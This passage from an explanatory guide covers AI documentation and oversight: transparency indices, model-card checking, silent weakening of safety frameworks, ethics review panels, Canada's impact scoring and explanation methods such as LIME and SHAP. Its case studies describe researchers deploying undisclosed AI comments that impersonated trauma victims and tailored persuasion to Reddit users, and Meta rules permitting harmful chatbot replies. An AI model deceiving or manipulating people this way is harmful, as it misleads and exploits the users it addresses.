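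*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, rather than single documents, on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

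The fall is partly due to a harder test. The researchers made several indicators more difficult to satisfy, and four of the companies were new to the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. But some developers also disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers of their results often can't rule out leakage.

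The two projects' results, published in the same month, differ sharply on xAI, which scored about 80% in the Atlas, among the highest, and 14 out of 100 in the index. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, subjects on which xAI had published a good deal. The index puts much more emphasis on data, computing and what happens after release. Readers therefore can't learn much from a completeness score without seeing the list of questions behind it.

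### What the linked documents add

Some information missing from a model card can be found in the documents it links to. Xu, Wang and Tan measured this in October 2026 for 26 code-writing models from ten publishers (*ES-Trace*, 2026). They looked for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as consent, licensing, wages and carbon emissions. A language model read each document and answered five increasingly demanding questions about each aspect, from whether the document mentions it to whether it gives something a reader can verify, such as a figure or a link. The score, from 0 to 5, was the number of consecutive yes answers.

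The model cards alone had a mean score of 1.77. When the researchers included the documents the cards referred to, for 77 documents in all, the mean rose to 2.82 and the share of aspects with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%. Most of the increase in the mean came from documents by the same publisher that were already listed in the card's structured data, such as the technical paper. For example, all 26 cards left out Hugging Face's special field for carbon emissions, although several of the papers gave a figure.

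The scoring method makes some increase likely because each aspect gets the best score any document earned, so an extra document can never lower it. The language model's scores exactly matched human readers' scores about three-quarters of the time. The scores measure only disclosure, so a developer that clearly documents low wages could score higher than one that pays well and publishes nothing. Wages, working conditions and legal employment remained poorly covered even with every link included.

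Following links can also lead to evidence about the wrong model. Xu and colleagues found several cases:

- The card for StarCoder2-15B links to a paper that gives emissions for the two smaller models in the family and promises the figure for the 15B model later.
- Two cards for older Qwen models link to code repositories that the developer has since renamed and that now describe Qwen3.
- The card for Code Llama gives 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training nine models, while the paper gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve, because the developer updated it after adding a larger size.

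Correcting for the wrong-model cases barely changed the overall averages, but any one of those cases could mislead a buyer interested in that model.

### Complete cards and true cards

A model card is complete if every field contains something useful, and accurate if its entries are correct, however few there are. Most of these surveys checked completeness against a list of fields, but checking accuracy requires a measurement from outside the card. If the fraud model flags 15% of sound applications and the figure on its card is 10%, the card could still get full marks for completeness.

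Most published results have no outside measurement to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) combined about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests). In 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

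These disagreements don't mean that half of all results are wrong, because the results that several organisations report may be unusual, and two honest testers can get different scores from different prompts or settings. Labels cause confusion too. Reuel and colleagues cite the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on a benchmark called MATH. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported that score for a section of MATH-500, one version of the test, so it isn't comparable with another model's score on the full MATH test.

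The information needed to settle such disagreements is usually missing. For 96.5% of the results, the report omitted at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the settings that control how the model generates text. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

### Checking a card

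A reviewer with a day to spend on a model card can check it in four steps.

1. Confirm the version. If the file is available, compare its hash with the one in the card. For a model that runs on a vendor's server, compare the exact model name and release date in the office's account with those in the card. Save a dated copy of the card.
2. Follow the references. Open every link and check that the document describes the same model, size and release. If two documents give different figures, ask the developer which one applies.
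3. Look for missing groups and uses. Before reading the card, list the people whom the system will affect and everything the office plans to do with it. Then mark each item that has a result, a warning or nothing.
4. Re-run one result. Take the model file or the live service, the test cases and the settings in the card, and count the errors again.

The reader should write the list in the third step before opening the card, because neat results for men and women can make them forget to ask about the self-employed.

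In the fourth step, the reviewer should choose which result to check, without telling the team in advance. If one of the 20 figures in a card is wrong, a random choice finds it only 5% of the time, so it makes more sense to pick the figure the approval depends on, such as the false-flag rate for the group most at risk.

If the reviewer uses the same model, cases and settings, the result should be the same or nearly the same. New cases are a stronger test because the team can't have tuned the model to them, but the results will also vary by chance. If the model really flags 10% of sound applications, a test on 400 new ones would usually produce between 28 and 52 flags. A count of 60 would be a good reason to delay approval until someone explains it. If the card lacks the settings needed for a re-run, the reviewer should ask for them and record that they were missing.

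A successful re-run supports the figure that was checked and gives some reason to trust the team's other figures, but a result reproduced on a test may not hold when the model is in use.

### Silent changes to safety frameworks

System cards often cite the developer's safety framework. This document sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, which tests the developer will run and what it will do if a model fails them. A reviewer can compare the tests in the card with those the framework promises. But if the developer removed a promised test from the framework shortly before the release, comparing the card with the current version won't reveal that the test is missing.

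*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers tell readers about such changes. It traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of frameworks from seven developers. For eight of the revisions, the developer had published an account of what was new, such as a changelog or a blog post. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

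On this strict reading, the accounts left out 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. For 134 of these, the account mentioned the general type of commitment but not the particular change, for example by stating that some requirements had become less prescriptive. If a vague mention is enough, the number falls to 118, or 30%. The lower figure is probably fairer to a developer that wrote a short summary in good faith, but the higher one is more relevant to a reviewer who relies on a particular promise.

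Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework's binding text. Counting the 173 new commitments as changes too lowers that share to just under half. Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, they left 70% of weakened commitments unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

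One of the weakened commitments was about how much a Google DeepMind model would have to speed up AI research before it counted as dangerous. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new text refers only to "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments in Zhu's study, and Zhu then decided the disputed cases. No one else coded any of the changes, and the reliability checks also used Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models agreed almost perfectly with the final codes on whether a change was material. Their agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was only about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even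 tentative conclusions is 0.667.

Most of that disagreement was about the line between a full and a vague announcement, the same line that separates the 64% from the 30%. The overall rates varied less. In the sample, the strict rate was 58% under the final codes and 52% and 55% under those of the two other models. Nobody has checked the results with human coders. The broad finding would probably hold if they did, but the exact percentages might change.

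The law doesn't close this gap, because developers can meet its requirements in general terms. California requires large developers to publish a changed framework with a justification within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice asks signatories for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change with its direction. A marked-up copy showing all edits would also work. Anthropic publishes these for some of its revisions but did not for its largest, in which 58 of 86 changes went unidentified on the strict reading.

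Until developers provide such lists, a reviewer can use a program to compare the old and new texts, but only if the reviewer has kept the old one. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file without changing the version label or web address, and two of the replacements contained material changes.

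## Running an ethics review

The fraud model's card can show that the model wrongly flags 10% of sound applications. In an ethics review, people outside the team consider whether catching fraud justifies those errors and whether the office should score applicants at all, which the card can't settle. Whoever sets up the review has to decide when it happens, who sits on the panel, what evidence the panel gets and what it can do if it objects.

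### Timing, members, evidence and powers

| When the panel meets | What it can still change | What it can't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone releases the money | The purpose, the choice of data, whether to build the model | How often the model errs, and for whom |
| Before launch | The threshold, the safeguards for applicants, whether to launch | How caseworkers and live applications will affect the results |
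| After a change, or on a fixed date | The conditions of use, whether to withdraw the model | Little, if the office has measured outcomes, but applicants have already borne any harm |

Early review can influence the decisions that are hardest to undo. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a review at Stanford University that takes place before funding. Even there, one researcher told them that the panel's concerns came too late, because the team had already collected the data in question. A later review can examine a finished system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), written for federal departments, recommends a review shortly before launch, with enough time left to fix problems, and suggests allowing one to three months. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective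 review*, want committees to review finished research as well, because some researchers treat advance approval as a hurdle.

The welfare office could reasonably hold a short review before it spends much, a full one before launch, and another whenever it adds a data source, lowers the threshold or extends the score to a different benefit. It should write down these triggers in advance so that the team making a change doesn't also decide whether the change matters.

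The panel needs people who understand the model and people who understand how it may affect applicants. In Canada, reviewers should have at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to choose outsiders, to record any payment and to be careful about reviewing each other's projects, because each side then has a reason to be lenient. It also recommends including people from affected groups where possible. Amsterdam, for example, consulted its Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients.

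A Canadian department should give its reviewers the data's provenance, the results of bias tests, the privacy assessment and, where possible, the model itself. The reviewers don't have to reproduce the results. This is a weakness, because a panel that reads an error rate without checking it will probably accept it even if it is wrong. The welfare office's panel could choose one important figure and ask someone outside the team to measure it again. It should also see the letter that a flagged applicant receives and find out how long the payment stops.

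Opinions differ most about what powers a review panel should have. A team may speak more openly to a panel that can only advise, but it can also ignore the advice. A panel that can impose conditions can turn a vague promise into a commitment, provided that someone later checks whether the team kept it. The power to refuse is for the rare project that no condition can fix. Of the 16 researchers whom Bernstein and colleagues interviewed, 11 thought the Stanford panel should have this power over especially problematic proposals, though five of the 11 strongly preferred that it exhaust discussion before using it. Some engineers feared that speculation about future misuse would stop important research. A medical researcher asked why a panel should have such authority if it faces no consequences when a project it approved goes wrong.

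### Why research ethics boards leave out society

Universities already have ethics boards, known as institutional review boards (IRBs) in the US and research ethics committees in the UK. The American rules grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers withheld treatment from Black men with the disease. The boards therefore protect research participants by checking that they have consented, that the risks to them are reasonable and that their data are safe.

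Review boards largely do not consider harm to people other than research participants. *Ethics & Society Review*, the website of the Stanford University panel, quotes the US regulation known as the Common Rule, under which a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a team tests a stress sensor on volunteers, the board will ask about the volunteers and not about employers who might later use the sensor to watch their staff. This limit is sensible because almost any discovery could eventually hurt someone, and a board with no limit could block research on speculation alone. But a team that trains a model on existing files may have no participants in the legal sense, so many boards decline to review its work.

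British policies have a similar bias. Gold and Purves (2026), in *Pushing the Limits*, looked for the research ethics policies of 24 leading UK universities and found 22. Most defined ethical risk in terms of human participants and their data. Thirteen mentioned the environment, usually without stating how much harm would trigger a review, so a project can use enormous amounts of computing power without being reviewed.

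Even papers on research involving participants often don't report an ethics review. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to analyze papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Among those that collected data from people, about 26% reported an independent ethics review (54% at one conference and 10% at the other). Some of the rest may have had a review and not mentioned it. The boards that conduct these reviews deal with research, so a welfare office that builds a model for its own use would normally have no such board to go to.

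### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover what its IRB left out. The founders wanted to reach every researcher, not only those who already cared about ethics, so they tied the review to money. A large AI institute at the university agreed not to release grants until researchers had completed the process, which runs as follows:

1. Researchers attach a statement of a page or more to the grant application. It names the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. It also sets out principles for reducing those risks and the design decisions that put each principle into practice.
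2. The institute judges scientific merit and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of the panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers don't see the rating.
4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most, then decides which to pass and which need a reply.
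5. Researchers who have to reply answer the comments, often by making commitments. A chair of the panel handles the exchange, which can take several rounds.
6. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which keeps the final decision.

Bernstein and colleagues added the requirement for principles and design decisions because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

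A project on sensing stress at work shows what the panel can achieve. The applicants recognised that oppressive employers or governments might misuse the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The applicants replied with a description of how they would protect their own data, but did not address commercial use after the research. They eventually committed to explaining the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, and the panel recommended funding. These explanations may influence other engineers, though they do not bind any employer.

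In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for replies on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several projects. In 26 of the 35 small proposals, the panel raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. Applicants wrote most often about unrepresentative data, while the panel most often added possible harm to particular groups.

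Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects, and 23 projects responded. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. Stanford University gives a 95% interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share could be well under half. The interval doesn't account for the 12 projects that didn't respond. If the review had influenced none of those, the share across all 35 would be roughly 40%.

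All respondents were willing to submit to the review again (interval 87% to 100%), though 37% of those who had passed without a further round would do so only if required. In interviews, only four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made because of the review. One of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. One engineer found the last round of replies "a little bit like busy work".

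These are researchers' reports about their own projects, and they do not measure harm avoided. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and some applicants had chosen the programme because it included the review. To measure harm, somebody would have to follow similar projects with and without a review for years after the technology left the laboratory. The evaluation does support the narrower claim that a panel can raise issues applicants miss and sometimes get them to change a plan.

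Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute, told the US National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million by November 2024. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The organisers learned that researchers without training in ethics need a detailed template. The template now includes questions about, for example, whose interests the project excludes and what happens if the tool malfunctions. The organisers also found it more useful to examine a tool in a particular setting than in the abstract. For a cancer diagnostic tool, for instance, the panel considered whether insurers might use it to deny claims.

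In one example, the developers of a tool for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic read the sample risks in the template and realised that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The panel thought their first safeguards were too weak. The developers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and came back to the panel for more help. The panel went on to develop a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI acknowledges that reviews take time and expertise, and suggests that a funder add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels instead of building a separate process.

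### Impact statements and codes of ethics

An approach that takes less work is to ask researchers to reflect and leave out most of the panel. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, positive and negative. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the requirement did not apply. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference did not reject papers because of the statement alone. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers, who received 13 of the more than 9,000 submissions. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

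Authors write such a statement after finishing the research, when it can change little beyond what they publish. Prunkl and colleagues also feared that these statements would be vague and create a false sense of security. They cite an earlier British experiment in which applicants for nanoscience grants had to list the risks of their work. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Those who engaged with larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields, which supports using a mixed panel.

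NeurIPS required the separate statement for one year, then replaced it in 2021 with a checklist. Authors state on it, among many other things, whether they discussed possible negative effects on society. They can answer no and explain why, and ethics reviewers still examine papers that others flag. The checklist is easier to complete and check than the statement was, but readers learn less about the authors' thinking from a yes than they would from even a poor paragraph.

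Written principles alone seem to do even less. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the ACM, a large professional society for computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical choice, and told some of them to consider the code when deciding. The researchers observed no effect compared with a control group. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, and people may answer invented scenarios differently from how they decide at work. But the study gives organisations no reason to expect that circulating a code will improve decisions. In Boyd's small experiment, engineers seemed to respond more to a datasheet, which describes the data in front of them.

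### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. They fill it in at the start of design and again before launch, and publish the final version. Under the current rules in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points and 41 about safeguards are worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, places the project at one of four impact levels.

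The level determines how much scrutiny follows. The table combines the current score bands with the requirements of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as they stood in April 2024.

| Level | Score | Outside experts | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
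| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A person | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the scoring works for a model that sorts old unemployment benefit claims awaiting recalculation. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department closes the claims in the unchanged group and checks a random selection by hand. The assessment used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 points for risk and 46 for safeguards.

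The model received 30 points, including 4 each for using personal information, combining several data sources and connecting to other computer systems, and smaller amounts for other answers. Its safeguards earned 29 of 46 points (63%), too few for a deduction, so its score was 30 / 126 = 23.8%, which is Level I. With 33 points instead of 30, the score would have been 26.2%, or Level II.

Several answers could easily have supplied those three points:

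- The assessor judged the effect on people's economic interests, health and dignity as "little to no impact", for 1 point each. If each step up the scale adds a point, choosing "moderate" for all three would have been enough. The form itself gives the worst case as a claimant who is owed a higher benefit and doesn't get it.
- The assessor answered that the algorithm would not be difficult to interpret or explain. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and elsewhere the form states that the system cannot produce reasons for its decisions.
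- The assessor answered that the clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they were people claiming unemployment benefits.

None of these answers is plainly false, and another careful official could have given different ones. At Level II, an outside expert would have had to review the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells these experts to check the assessor's answers first and, if they find a discrepancy, to stop until the department has resolved it. But the expert review is required only if the assessor's own answers reach Level II, so a system wrongly scored below that level can miss the check that would expose the error. The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme partly addressed this problem. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants completed an ethics checklist themselves, but staff or outside experts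 generally still looked at proposals that raised no immediate issue.

Canada has since tightened the questions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) requires assessors to say how they reached their judgement about rights and whether they measured the system's performance for different groups. A new question covers how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone. The department has also issued a guide to make answers more consistent, according to its page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. But seven of the revised questions still require the assessor to choose a point between "little to no impact" and "very high impact". Assessors who don't know an answer are instructed to select the option with the lowest score, so a project looks safer when they don't know about a risk.

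The deduction for safeguards can matter as much as the judgements about risk. Suppose the welfare model scored 92 of 169 points under the current rules, or 54%, which is Level III. If it has 61 of the 77 points for safeguards, it stays at Level III. One more point takes it past the 80% mark, which cuts its score to 78.2, or 46%, and moves it down to Level II, where the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision. Many of the safeguard points are for having a process, such as a documented test for bias, regardless of what the test found.

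### Zurich and Meta

In two cases that became public in 2025, reviewers examined a project before it went ahead in a form that caused an outcry.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds in a real debate. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the forum's users. Some of the accounts they used posed as people with relevant experience, such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model guessed the age, gender and politics of the person being answered from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment on 26 April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

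A faculty ethics committee had considered the plan in April 2024. According to the university's statement to the press, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding. If the researchers had been required to comply with the rules, the study probably could not have gone ahead in that form, because the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The moderators reported that the committee had seen a plan for arguments based on general values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, the committee announced stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

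This was deception of human subjects, which research ethics committees exist to examine, and the committee identified the main problems. But it had no power to insist that they be fixed, and no rule required changes to be sent back to it for review.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, false medical information in some circumstances, and statements that demean people on the basis of race. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic but said that the passages about children were mistaken and contrary to its policies, and that it had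 removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The approvers in this case had the rules themselves, with sample requests and acceptable answers, so they could have read the passages. Reuters did not establish how closely the chief ethicist had read them, whether anyone had objected, or whether the ethicist could have blocked the document alone. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewers missed the problem or raised it and were overruled. Either way, the approval gave no assurance about the content, and the company changed the rules only when a journalist asked about them.

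### Help for the project or cover for the organisation

Critics of ethics review warn of "ethics-washing", which means using a review to look responsible without changing much. Bernstein and colleagues accept that a panel that is too lenient could enable this. In their survey, 73% of respondents agreed that the review made public criticism of their project less likely. That is a good result if the review improved the projects, but researchers would value the same protection from a review that changed nothing.

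Readers can also give a score more authority than it deserves. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* says that an impact assessment "concluded" that its passport tool has "little to no impact" on Canadians and that nothing is missing from its protections for privacy and security. "Little to no impact" is the definition of Level I, which a department can reach by answering its own questionnaire, with no outside expert, but readers may well take it for an independent finding.

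Review is still useful. With modest resources, the Stanford panel added issues to about three-quarters of the small proposals. Review is also the only safeguard described so far in which people consider whether a project's purpose is acceptable. A system that nobody should build can still have a sound datasheet and an accurate model card. Review leaves evidence as well. Because the Zurich committee had recorded its doubts, the public could learn that the researchers had been warned, which made it harder for them to present the approval as an endorsement.

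The number of refusals is a poor guide to whether a panel is serious. Stanford's panel supported all 41 proposals in its first year, which could mean that the projects were mostly harmless, that discussion improved the bad ones or that the panel was too lenient. The conditions a panel attaches to its approval are more informative. If the welfare office's panel approves the model without conditions, the office can cite that approval for years. The panel could instead approve the model on condition that it wrongly flags no more than 12% of sound applications from self-employed people, and require the head of investigations to publish the actual rate on 1 June so that anyone can check whether the office complied.

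## Using post-hoc explanations alongside the records

A review panel might also require that caseworkers see a reason with every flag. The office's records don't contain one, because they describe how the team built the model, not why a particular application scored high. A separate program can produce a reason afterwards by running altered versions of the application through the model and comparing the scores.

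Suppose the fraud model gives an application a score of 0.9, above the threshold of 0.7, and only two features of the application matter. The rent is high for the declared income (A), and the applicant recently moved house (B). The model would give these scores to the four possible versions:

| High rent (A) | Recent move (B) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 |
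| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It builds a local surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates the black box only for cases similar to the one in question. It works as follows:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can recognise, each of which can be present or absent. For a letter these might be words, and for a photograph, patches of similar pixels.
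2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing parts at random.
3. Run every copy through the black box and note the score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear formula with only a few parts to the scores, so that the weighted sum of squared errors is as small as possible. The numbers in the formula are the explanation.

In the two-feature case, suppose the original gets a weight of 1, the copies with one feature removed get 0.5 each, and the copy with neither feature gets 0.25. The best formula is then roughly 0.11 + 0.43A + 0.33B. It gives the original a score of 0.88 instead of 0.9 because no formula of this kind can match all four scores. With equal weights, the numbers for A and B would be 0.40 and 0.30. With nearly all the weight close to the original, they would approach 0.50 and 0.40. The explanation therefore depends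 on the user's choice of weights, even though the model stays the same.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fit badly if the model behaves irregularly even near the case being explained, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. The choice of parts also limits what the formula can explain. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

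### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It starts from the model's score with no features known, adds the features one at a time, and credits each with the change it causes. Since the change can depend on the order, SHAP averages each feature's credit over all possible orders.

If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5 and gets 0.3, and B then raises it to 0.9 and gets 0.4. If B comes first, it gets 0.2 and A gets 0.5. The averages are:

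- A: (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4
- B: (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3

They add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions. The attributions must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

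These conditions make the division fair, but people can easily misread the result. In the table, high rent alone adds 0.3 to the score, a recent move alone adds 0.2, and having both adds another 0.2. SHAP splits that last 0.2 evenly between them, so the caseworker sees "high rent: 0.4" and can't tell that the combination matters. The caseworker might conclude that the score would fall by 0.4 without the high rent, when it would fall by 0.5.

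SHAP values are also usually estimates. Twenty features have over a million combinations, so the software samples some of them. Most models can't score an application with the rent missing, so the software fills the gap with rents from other applications and averages the scores. It often treats the features as unrelated when it does this, so it may pair a very low income with a very high rent, which few real applicants have.

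### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Without the recent move, the applicant's score would have been 0.5, below the threshold, and without the high rent it would have been 0.4. Both statements are true of the model, and an applicant can understand them without knowing what an attribution is.

Usually many changes would alter the result, so someone has to choose which to report. Some, such as being ten years younger, are useless to the applicant. Others, such as a lower rent, would reduce the score without making the claim more honest.

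People seem to like counterfactual explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to counterfactuals, LIME or a third method. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, trust is a doubtful measure of an explanation's quality, because a good explanation of a bad model should reduce trust.

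### Testing a cue that the records reveal

Explanations are most useful when the records suggest what to look for. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect arthritis in X-rays, and the provenance records show that a third of the scans came from a specialist clinic that stamps its initials in the corner. Most of the clinic's patients have arthritis, so the model could score well by detecting the stamp, and would then fail on patients from elsewhere.

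The team can check whether an explanation of the model's output highlights the stamp on scans that carry it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise using scans that contain the suspected cue and explaining the outcome it is thought to favour, in this case arthritis. To test this, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a model to estimate bone age. When the tag was known in advance, the four highlighting methods they tried pointed to it.

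But these methods also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it. A highlighted stamp is therefore only a reason to test the model more directly. The team can paste the stamp onto 500 scans that the model classifies as healthy and count how many it now classifies as arthritis. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of count to label a model as flawed if more than 85% of its answers switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for every cue they tested.

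An explanation can also expose a gap in the records. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of the messages containing it were about atheism. A second model, trained after the researchers removed many such words, did worse on the held-out messages (88.6%) but better on newly collected web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Anyone who compared only the held-out scores would have chosen the worse model. The datasheet should mention the headers.

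### Cues that nobody suspects

Explanations are much less reliable when nobody knows what to look for. In an early experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, explanations helped students spot a model's flaw. The researchers deliberately trained a poor model to distinguish wolves from huskies, using only pictures in which the wolves stood on snow and the huskies did not. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the model before seeing explanations and three afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. But the students had clues about what to look for. The snow was plainly visible, one example was a husky on snow that the model had called a wolf, and the researchers asked the students how the model told the animals apart.

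In a harder test, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw a sound model, and others saw one that relied on an irrelevant cue. Only some received a warning that such cues might exist. The table shows the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Model and instructions | No explanation | Highlighted pixels | Named concepts | Influential training images |
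|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, no warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Flawed, no warning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sound, warning | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Flawed, warning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people somewhat less willing to recommend the flawed model, but no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only the group using named concepts did. That group's method, TCAV, measures how strongly a model depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance, and good provenance records can supply that concept. Some cues are hard to detect even with this approach. When the researchers blurred the backgrounds of images instead of adding a tag, the methods had trouble detecting the blur even though the researchers knew about it.

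A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues. It measures how well one can distinguish a flawed model's explanations from a sound model's, and finds that the explanations often contain useful information, though often in a form that people can't see. This may help build better automatic detectors, but it doesn't help a caseworker who looks at a highlighted picture. A team that doesn't already suspect a flaw also has no sound model for comparison.

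### Methods that disagree

Two explanation methods may give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 had often encountered disagreements. One recalled a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and weighed against refusal according to another.

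The researchers then compared six methods on tables of data, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed more often on which five features were most important, but any two lists of five must share at least three when there are only seven features. On news text, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when they used the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). Two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

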